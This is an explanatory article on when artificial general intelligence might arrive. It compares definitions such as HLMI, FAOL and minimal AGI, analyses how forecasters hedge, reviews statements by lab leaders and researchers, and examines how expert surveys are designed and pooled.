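# Is artificial general intelligence years or decades away? How experts disagree, how reports hedge, and what readers take from them

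## What a forecast of AGI states, and what a hedge does to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. A small community of researchers took up the name in the 1990s, at a low point for the field, as Musser (2026) recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The largest AI companies now openly pursue AGI. People who follow the subject use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

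A checkable forecast of AGI states an event, a date, and the probability that the event happens by that date. Most public statements lack at least one of these. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He gave a date and a loose description of the event (human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities), but no probability. The stock phrase "decades, if not centuries" has no threshold or probability, and its date could fall anywhere from the 2040s to the 2300s. The two statements may contradict each other, but neither contains enough detail to tell. Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg came closer to a full forecast when he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI", a term he also defined, by 2028, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind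 co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

### What would count as arrival

Experts do not even agree that AGI is still to come. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were already AGI because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI whom Musser interviewed, denies that even today's models qualify, since a truly intelligent machine would learn better from far less reading. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition, and asked for clearer milestones. Part of the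 problem is the word "most". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that OpenAI's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and how many are enough.

One solution is to score AI systems against a defined standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and splits general intelligence into ten domains. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%.

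More often, forecasters replace the term AGI with a test of their own. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, Barnett (2020) asked *When will the first general AI system be devised* and set four conditions. Manifold, a rival prediction market, has a question with the same title and conditions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers in autumn 2023 about two thresholds, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes another test, used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters. *Takeoff Forecast*, from the scenario project AI 2027, uses the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as its milestone.

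| Threshold | What has to exist | Physical work | Cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | An agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | No | No condition |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One unified system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a broad knowledge exam and a programming exam, and assembles a model car | Yes, the model car | No cost condition; one demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the car |
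| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Machines that do every task better than human workers | Not excluded | Cheaper than people; feasible, even if nobody adopts it |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Machines that could do every occupation better than human workers | Not excluded | As for HLMI |
| AGI (LEAP) | A system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | On the market, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
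| SAR (AI 2027) | A system that does the best human AI researcher's job, only faster | No | Cheap enough to run many copies |

Minimal AGI has the lowest human standard, the typical person, and requires no physical work. Legg's proposed test is harder than the definition suggests, though. A system would have to pass on all typical cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to its workings would have to search for months without finding a weak point. LEAP's version requires one system to match a very good professional in every desk occupation, but allows it to fail a tenth of the tasks and cost several times as much as a person. HLMI makes neither allowance, and machines that met it would also satisfy LEAP's performance and cost conditions. HLMI is easier in that it doesn't require a product on the market and the "machines" could be many separate specialists.

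SAR is the narrowest of the six, covering a single occupation, which is a reason to expect it early, but not everyone does. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computer and mathematical work. The Metaculus conditions are hard to place. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, argues in its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that they are both too strict, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and too lax, because a system could meet them without being able to complete a long project or have a new scientific idea.

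The aggregate forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They told respondents to assume no major disruption to science for the HLMI question but not for the FAOL question. Before the FAOL question, they had respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have shifted the answers. Some respondents may have pictured machines actually taking over the jobs, although both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If respondents had the same event in mind both times, the gap is a framing effect, caused by the wording of the questions rather than their content. Whichever explanation is right,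 a writer who reports that AI researchers expect AGI in 2047 has chosen the HLMI date over one 69 years later.

Definitions also change as people copy them. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's instruction ruled out. 80,000 Hours describes HLMI as doing every task better "or" more cheaply, where the survey had "and". A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's own post changes LEAP's 90th percentile to "the top human performance".

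Forecasts that differ in wording may also refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so past lags may not apply to AI. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. It is harder to judge how much of the overall disagreement this explains. Sarma and colleagues conclude that it explains some, but that a substantial part remains, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

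### One forecaster, several true sentences

Even when AGI is precisely defined, the same forecast can be described in ways that sound like different forecasts. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI, by some definite threshold, will arrive by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2036 and a 75% chance by the end of 2050. The remaining 25% covers later arrival or none at all. The median forecast, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2036.

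This forecaster can truthfully say that AGI could arrive within two years, since a one in ten chance is a real possibility. It is also true that the forecaster gives even odds of AGI within a decade. The forecaster can add that there is a one in four chance AGI is more than 24 years away, as long as listeners understand that this includes never. The same person might sound like an enthusiast to someone who heard only the first statement and a sceptic to someone who heard only the last.

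The numbers give more information than any of these sentences. The forecaster puts 40% on 2029 to 2036, or about 5% a year, the same yearly rate as in 2027 and 2028. From 2037 to 2050 the rate drops below 2% a year. The forecast has no average date because it includes some probability that AGI never arrives. If 2028 ends without AGI and nothing else has changed, the forecaster has to drop the 10% assigned to 2027 and 2028 and scale the remaining 90% up to 100%. The new median is the year in which the original running total reaches 55%, which is late 2039 if the probability is spread evenly between 2037 and 2050. The median has moved about three years later, even though the forecaster made no mistake and there was no news about AI.

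In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution of roughly this shape, for two reasons. First, informed people disagree widely, so anyone who gives a narrow range of years is assuming that equally informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be closer to the truth, when they will be about half the time. Second, many of the experts whom the public associates with "short" or "long" timelines hold broad distributions themselves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading voice for short timelines, forecasts when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from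 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and about a 10% chance of a later one. That range includes both "years away" and "decades away". Ord suggests that much of the dispute comes from people describing "different parts of the same elephant". Those who worry about catastrophe mention the early years because an early arrival would matter most, while more conservative people mention the later years because they are more likely.

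Ord's argument for a wide range is strong as advice on how to state a view but weaker as a guide to what the view should be. Disagreement among peers is a reason to widen one's range only to the extent that they are answering the same question, and Ord concedes that each person uses these terms differently. A very wide range is also nearly impossible to score within a working lifetime. Ord anticipates the worry that a wide range excuses inaction, and answers that a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not plan as if it will stay quiet.

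### Six kinds of hedge

Few people publish a full probability distribution for when AGI will arrive. Most hedge instead, with wording that makes a claim less certain, narrows what it covers or identifies whose view it is.

The most common hedge is a probability word. In a statement that Forethought quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". "Most likely" might mean a better than even chance, or only that no other two-year window is more likely. These meanings can differ widely. In Kokotajlo's forecast, AGI will probably not arrive in the year given as most likely.

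To interpret a range of dates, readers need to know how much probability it covers and whose uncertainty it measures. Hassabis's "two to three years" comes without a probability, while Ord's 3 to 100 years is an 80% interval. Other ranges measure disagreement between groups, each of which might be quite confident in its own forecast. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, reports such a range, from "just a couple of years to more than two decades". AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests wording that separates an expert's uncertainty from disagreement among experts. It gives the median expert's probabilities for the automation of all tasks or occupations as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, then describes in a separate sentence how much experts disagree about 2048.

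"At least ten years" sets a minimum but no maximum, so eleven years and three hundred satisfy it equally well. The phrase sounds close to certain, but the forecaster in the worked example would give it only even odds. A month after the first statement, Amodei set a maximum: "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". That sentence also has two probability words, and the maximum is much the strongest claim of the three, because it is the one that 2030 passing without AGI would count heavily against.

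Readers can easily miss the conditions attached to a forecast. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional chance is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they treat the panel's separate medians as one person's view. The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for the result includes the phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so a reader who stops at the heading will put even odds about seven years too early. The HLMI date of 2047 is also conditional. It assumes that science continues without major disruption, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely a disruption is.

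*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI in detail, with dates, but does not give the probability that events will unfold that way. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course". According to Forethought, by the time the team was writing, 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median but an illustrative early case, yet many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction.

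The last kind of hedge attributes the claim to an unnamed group. 80,000 Hours sums up its review with "experts think AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility", and adds that "many think it'll be much longer". The article names five groups and gives figures for each, but anyone who sees the sentence quoted alone can't tell which experts it means, how many there are, or what probability counts as "realistic". "Many" could be 30% of a field or 70%. Consultancies' "many researchers believe" leaves out the same details. This kind of hedge also replaces a claim about AI with a claim about opinion, so it would still be true if AGI arrived next week.

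## What named experts and company leaders have said

A public statement about AGI shows only what one person thought on the day they made it. The date matters because several of the most quoted forecasts are from 2024 or earlier, before much of the progress that has since changed people's minds.

| Person | Date of statement | Event | When | Probability or hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional |
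| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years | None |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | "Powerful AI", above Nobel Prize level in many fields | After another year or two of scaling | "Likely", if the scaling laws hold |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | AI smarter than humans | In 5 to 20 years | "Without much confidence" |
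| Yann LeCun | January 2024 | AGI | "Years, if not decades" | None |
| Andrew Ng | 2024 or earlier | AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | "In our lifetime" | "I hope", "I'm not sure" |
| Rodney Brooks | May 2019 | AGI with human-level capabilities | 2300 | None |

### Dates within a few years

Legg's forecast is the easiest to check because it comes due in thirteen months. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His earlier figure was 50%. A miss would be only weak evidence against his judgment, since the provisional figure leaves a 35% chance of one.

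Hassabis is forecasting a more capable system than Legg is. Kanchwala describes Hassabis's proposed test as training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human could do that, so a system could pass Legg's test and still fall far short of this one. Both forecasts could therefore be right, with a system passing Legg's test first and Hassabis's a year or two later.

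Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". According to Varanasi's late-2024 round-up, *Here's how far we are from AGI*, he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields, works independently and is easy to copy. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had expected a model of roughly that standard by 2026 or 2027. In the World Economic Forum's transcript he replies, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off." His reason was a feedback loop in which models good at coding and AI research help build better models. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, but pointed out that AI can't speed up every part of the loop, such as making chips. He could easily see the process taking "a few years" and found it very hard to see it taking longer, which sets only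 a vague upper limit.

By June 2026, Amodei had made his forecast conditional on the scaling laws, which describe how AI improves as developers use more computing power. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI is likely if they continue "for only a year or two longer". That puts powerful AI between about mid-2027 and mid-2028. He cites over a decade of evidence for the scaling laws but doesn't estimate how likely they are to continue, so his forecast has no overall probability. In January 2025 he had thought 2026 or 2027 most likely. Over the next seventeen months, the middle of his range moved about a year later, and the expected wait fell only from about two years to eighteen months.

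In late 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believed that progress toward AGI would be especially clear toward the end of the decade, according to Varanasi. That could mean that AGI exists in 2030 or that it is still far off. Elon Musk was much more definite, forecasting AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's running scorecard of public predictions, marks that forecast as missed.

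### Decades, and the year 2300

The best-known sceptical quotations are older. In January 2024 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that AGI was "not around the corner" and would take "years, if not decades". Ng, a leading AI researcher, said, "I hope we get there in our lifetime, but I'm not sure." Varanasi reports both remarks. Neither man gave a minimum number of years, and LeCun's "years" could include Hassabis's two or three. LeCun was firmer that AGI would arrive gradually, with no single moment when somebody switches it on. Ng set a high threshold for AGI, and his examples of intellectual tasks included driving a car, flying a plane and writing a doctoral thesis. AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since, so neither quotation reliably shows what the speaker thinks now.

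Another of Varanasi's experts, Richard Socher, who runs an AI search company, gave different timelines for two definitions of AGI. He expected AI to automate 80% of jobs within three to five years and was willing to call that AGI. He gave a range of 10 to 200 years for a system that also learns like a human and has human visual and motor intelligence.

The year 2300 comes from Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory. He gave it in a blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, published on 17 May 2019 according to *AI has been delayed*, a short note on another blog. Brooks recalls a survey of 18 people for a book by Martin Ford, in which the average answer was about 2099 and his own was 2200. He then writes, "In retrospect I wish I had said 2300", and adds that he has been using that year in recent talks. He gives no probability or calculation for either year, and no new evidence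 for the extra century. He also admits that he was an outlier who may have skewed the average a little. On his figures, it would have been about 2093 without him.

The argument in the post supports a much earlier date than 2300. Brooks reasons that because people can drive, a machine with human-level general intelligence must be able to drive too, so AGI cannot come before fully self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving car project, expected those cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Counting from 2019, that would put the earliest arrival of AGI between 2049 and 2069. Brooks calls this "a very low bound", but he doesn't explain why AGI would take more than two centuries longer. He is frank about how he reasons in another post, *An Analogy For The State Of AI*: "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works."

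Even the lower bound is less secure than it looks, because Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread, not when a car could first drive as well as a person. A reader made a similar objection under the post, quoting Urmson's forecast of small deployments within five years. Brooks answered that those would be confined to limited areas, and that the 30 to 50 years referred to cars that could go anywhere. By August 2026 he was making a similar distinction himself in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, where he treats research and mass adoption as separate processes and complains that forecasters jump between them. He also describes how a driverless Waymo taxi dropped him at the wrong place the night before. The later post gives no date for AGI.

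*AI has been delayed* describes Brooks's view as a prediction that AGI "will not occur before 2300". That wording turns his best guess into a minimum. It rules out a date like 2150, which a forecaster whose best guess is 2300 may still think quite possible.

### What changed people's minds

Hassabis's estimates have shortened overall since late 2024, when Varanasi reported that he expected human-level reasoning to take at least a decade. In early 2025 he gave a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade, and at Davos in January 2026 he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". At around that time, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported his view as "five to ten years at the earliest". That sounds later, although his 50% estimate also left half the probability after 2030. In April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, according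 to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. At Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, he said 2030, "plus or minus a year". By October his estimate was two to three years, or roughly late 2028 to late 2029.

From early 2025 until the Stanford talk, his forecast stayed centred near 2030, but he grew more confident and narrowed the margin to a year either way. In October he moved the centre about a year earlier. The automatic transcript of the Stanford talk prints the year as "20, 30", which a hurried reader could take for twenty or thirty years. 澎湃新闻 gives the same forecast as three to five years with an error of no more than one year, which seems to count the margin twice.

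At Davos Hassabis also explained why he did not expect AGI sooner. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the output, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He thought AI still could not come up with a good question or hypothesis, and he did not know whether it could improve itself without human involvement. At Stanford he said that AI agents had become useful that year and that several developments had come sooner than he expected. 澎湃新闻 links the October revision partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, and mentions its $2.1 billion funding round and its drug candidates. The funding and drug candidates are weak evidence about general intelligence, and they do not show that AI has gained any of the missing abilities.

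Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind is the best known. His work on neural networks underlies today's systems. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In a post that year, which Varanasi quotes, he wrote, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence," which means between 2028 and 2043. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*.

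Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. That progress is strong evidence that AI can do difficult intellectual work, but mathematics is one of the fields that Hassabis had singled out as easier to automate. People still disagree about what it implies for every other field. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

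### Do company leaders name early dates to raise money?

AI companies need enormous sums, and investors will pay more for a company that expects to transform the economy soon than for one that expects to do so in forty years. Critics suspect that this influences the dates companies give for AGI. Brooks writes of "hype-notists" who "manipulate capital markets through their promises", and heise online calls the search for AGI a fig leaf for burning billions of dollars. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, "also reads as a positioning statement".

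Hassabis shares some of the suspicion. At Stanford, he called some of his peers "way too certain" and suggested there were "maybe" ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of the industry's messaging. He named nobody and was talking more about AI's effects on society than about when AGI would arrive. Earlier in the same conversation, he had predicted AGI's arrival date, give or take a year.

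A motive to exaggerate makes a statement weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose a chief executive who privately expects AGI within five years has a 90% chance of saying so in public, and one who privately expects it later has a 60% chance of saying the same, because investors like to hear it. A listener who starts with even odds about what the executive believes should move only to 60% after hearing the early date (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). If executives who privately expect AGI later had only a 10% chance of naming an early date, the listener should move to 90%. In both cases the statement is some evidence that the executive expects AGI within five years, but that belief could be mistaken with or without a motive to exaggerate.

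The same logic gives extra weight to people who speak against their own interest. Brooks relied on it when he quoted Urmson, who was running a driverless-car company and still said 30 to 50 years. Some early dates also come from people with less to gain financially. Hinton left Google in 2023, partly to speak more freely about the risks, according to Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026). Miles Brundage, who had led AGI readiness at OpenAI, left in 2024 and still expected that within a few years AI could do anything a person can do remotely on a computer. Kokotajlo also left OpenAI. Former employees may keep shares, so they are not perfectly disinterested, but they no longer need to raise money for a company.

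Amodei's behaviour is harder to interpret. In September 2026 he argued for slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, as PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). On 30 November, soon after Anthropic's shares began trading, he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so it is hard to count the delay as proof that Amodei was acting against the company's interest, even though it looks like a sacrifice. We can't tell from one morning's price what investors were thinking, particularly after a weekend of unconfirmed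 rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

Some critics say Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position or slow competitors. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects this charge because Amodei seems to feel a real duty to describe what is coming. Outsiders can hardly test that judgement of his character. The bigger problem with the charge is that nothing an AI company's leader does could count against it if critics treat both promising AGI soon and delaying a model for safety as salesmanship.

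The commercial motive also doesn't explain well why forecasts change over time. Hassabis was already running a large AI lab in 2024, when he still said AGI was at least a decade away. Isomorphic Labs closed its funding round in May 2026, five months before he shortened his estimate. Competition may have added pressure in between, but the progress he describes explains the change at least as well.

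People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join AGI companies, which is another, simpler reason why the people who run those companies tend to expect it soon. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that investors "were quite confused" when he pitched DeepMind to them in 2010, and that the founders took no salary. He believed AGI was worth attempting before the money came. He said that, given the choice, he would have built it in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it then arrived perhaps ten years later.

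Sceptics also have stakes in the debate. Brooks has founded several robotics companies, including iRobot and Robust.AI, and has published a scorecard of his predictions every year since 2018, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes. He has a reputation for caution to protect. An academic who has spent a career on a rival approach to AI also stands to lose if today's methods are enough to reach AGI. Investors don't always side with the optimists. In 2019 Kai-Fu Lee, a large investor in Chinese AI companies, doubted Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 and promised to eat them if it came true.

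A forecaster's motive is therefore a reason to look for better evidence, such as a track record. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic about recent progress, while most other forecasters expected it to be slower than it was, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### Who gets quoted

Statements by named experts can establish the range of informed opinion. Hassabis and Hinton don't expect AGI to take decades, and Erdil doesn't expect it by 2030, so a few quotations are enough to refute the claim that all serious researchers hold either view.

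These quotations can't show how common each view is, because journalists choose whom to quote for prominence or contrast. Four of the eight people in Varanasi's round-up were chief executives of AI companies or labs, a far larger share than in the field as a whole. Scienceline contrasts Amodei's estimate of a couple of years with the view of unnamed sceptics that AGI may take "decades or even centuries". Brooks, the only person here who has named a year centuries away, was an outlier among the 18 people in Ford's survey. A reader who sees Amodei and Brooks quoted in the same paragraph can't tell how many experts share either view.

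## What surveys and forecasting panels found

Unlike a handful of quotations, a survey can show how common a view is, because everyone in a defined group gets the same question. Researchers have surveyed each other about human-level AI for more than fifty years. The dates they get depend on whom they ask and how they word the question, and the size of the wording effect surprised the people running the surveys.

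### From 1972 to 2022

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, keeps a list of timeline surveys that begins in 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022. The polls of the 2000s were small, and their results varied widely. The median was 2085 among 26 technologists in 2005, and 2040 among 21 people at an AGI conference in 2009. AI Impacts warns that several of these groups probably contained too many optimists, and the conference attendees are an obvious example.

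Müller and Bostrom gave a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Later surveys used the same term for a standard that is much harder to meet. The 170 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. The median answer was around 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

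Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were leading experts, meaning that they were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The AGI researchers were the group most likely to reply, and Walsh suspected that they leaned toward early dates. Their median date was 2040, a decade earlier than the most cited authors' median of 2050.

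*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 1,634 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, whether or not they were interested in AGI. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The survey was the first to use the strict definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

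In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked about several levels of automation instead of a single threshold. In 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences about what share of the tasks humans are paid to do machines could take over. The median respondent thought 21.5% was already feasible, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and a 50% chance of reaching 99% in 50. These researchers therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as getting from the 2018 level to 90%. Forecasts also varied by conference, and those at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them.

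| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | About 2040–2050 |
| 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | 2061 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of three conferences | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of paid tasks | 2043; 2068 |
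| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 | "Human-level machine intelligence" | 2060 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports the 2019 survey, which questioned both new people and some who had answered in 2016. The new respondents gave 2060, much like the earlier group. The people who answered twice had moved from 2062 to 2076, so after three years of progress their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. That group was small, though, and the change was not statistically significant. It shows at most that timelines haven't always shortened, and it is poor evidence that the field as a whole had become more sceptical.

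The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2059, and the final analysis of the 2022 survey put it at 2060. Grace (2022) described the timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016. The expected wait had dropped from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys.

In these surveys, researchers don't seem to work out their date for HLMI from their dates for smaller steps, such as writing a bestseller or folding laundry. In 2019, respondents expected many milestones sooner than their colleagues had in 2016, yet their date for human-level AI was about the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year. The 2023 respondents even gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared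 in both surveys. The HLMI date seems to reflect an overall impression of the field, which can change a lot in one eventful year.

### How 2,778 people produced one date

In October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. The project's methods page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists 18,459 working email addresses, a 15% response rate and a $50 reward for taking part. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias by seniority, but people with strong feelings about AI may still have been keener to answer.

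The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If 2027 passes without HLMI, the forecast will lose very little credibility, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance.

Respondents gave forecasts as pairs of probabilities and years, and none were asked for "the year AGI arrives". Half got the fixed-probabilities version, where they filled in the number of years until each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The other half got the fixed-years version, where they filled in a probability for each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, though the longest period for HLMI was 40 years. Both versions give points on the same curve, so a consistent person should give matching answers to both.

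The two versions of the question produced very different answers. The group that filled in years gave even odds of HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, while the group that filled in probabilities gave even odds within 34 years, by 2057. The published 2047 is a blend of the two. The same thing happened in 2016 and 2022, so it is a stable feature of how people answer. The periods listed in the question, 10, 20 and 40 years, may cause the difference by suggesting that forty years is a reasonable time to consider. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022, however, so the shift toward earlier dates does not depend on how the question was asked.

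The researchers then had to fit a full curve to each person's three points and combine several thousand curves into one. For each person they used a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable settings. Such a curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not three, though it often comes close. The median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%, and a gamma curve that passes through the first two reaches 90% at about 53 years. Some fits are worse. In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski shows a respondent who thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years and whose fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. But when he replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result barely changed.

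How the answers are pooled matters more. For each year, the researchers averaged everyone's probabilities. Averaging the years people gave would have been misleading, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among respondents who answered in years, the median time until a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities lets a minority with extreme answers shift the result. Suppose three people give full automation by 2060 a chance of 1%, 4% and 70%. The mean is 25%, although two of the three put the chance below 5%. The median is 4%. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the survey answers for 2040 and 2060, where a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For late dates, a minority who think automation may never happen pull the average down instead. The mean curve for HLMI therefore reaches 20% in 2031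 but 80% only in 2110. For FAOL it reaches 80% in 2843.

The year 2843 comes from averaging the answers of people who think full automation is practically certain by then and people who still think it very unlikely, so it isn't anyone's forecast. Adamczewski prefers the median to the mean, though with very low confidence that it is better. He is far more confident that reports should show how widely the answers ranged. Among respondents who gave a chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median was 30%, but about one in seven said 4% or less and about one in seven said 75% or more. The narrow shaded band around the published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the answers varied. It narrowed in 2023 only because more people took part.

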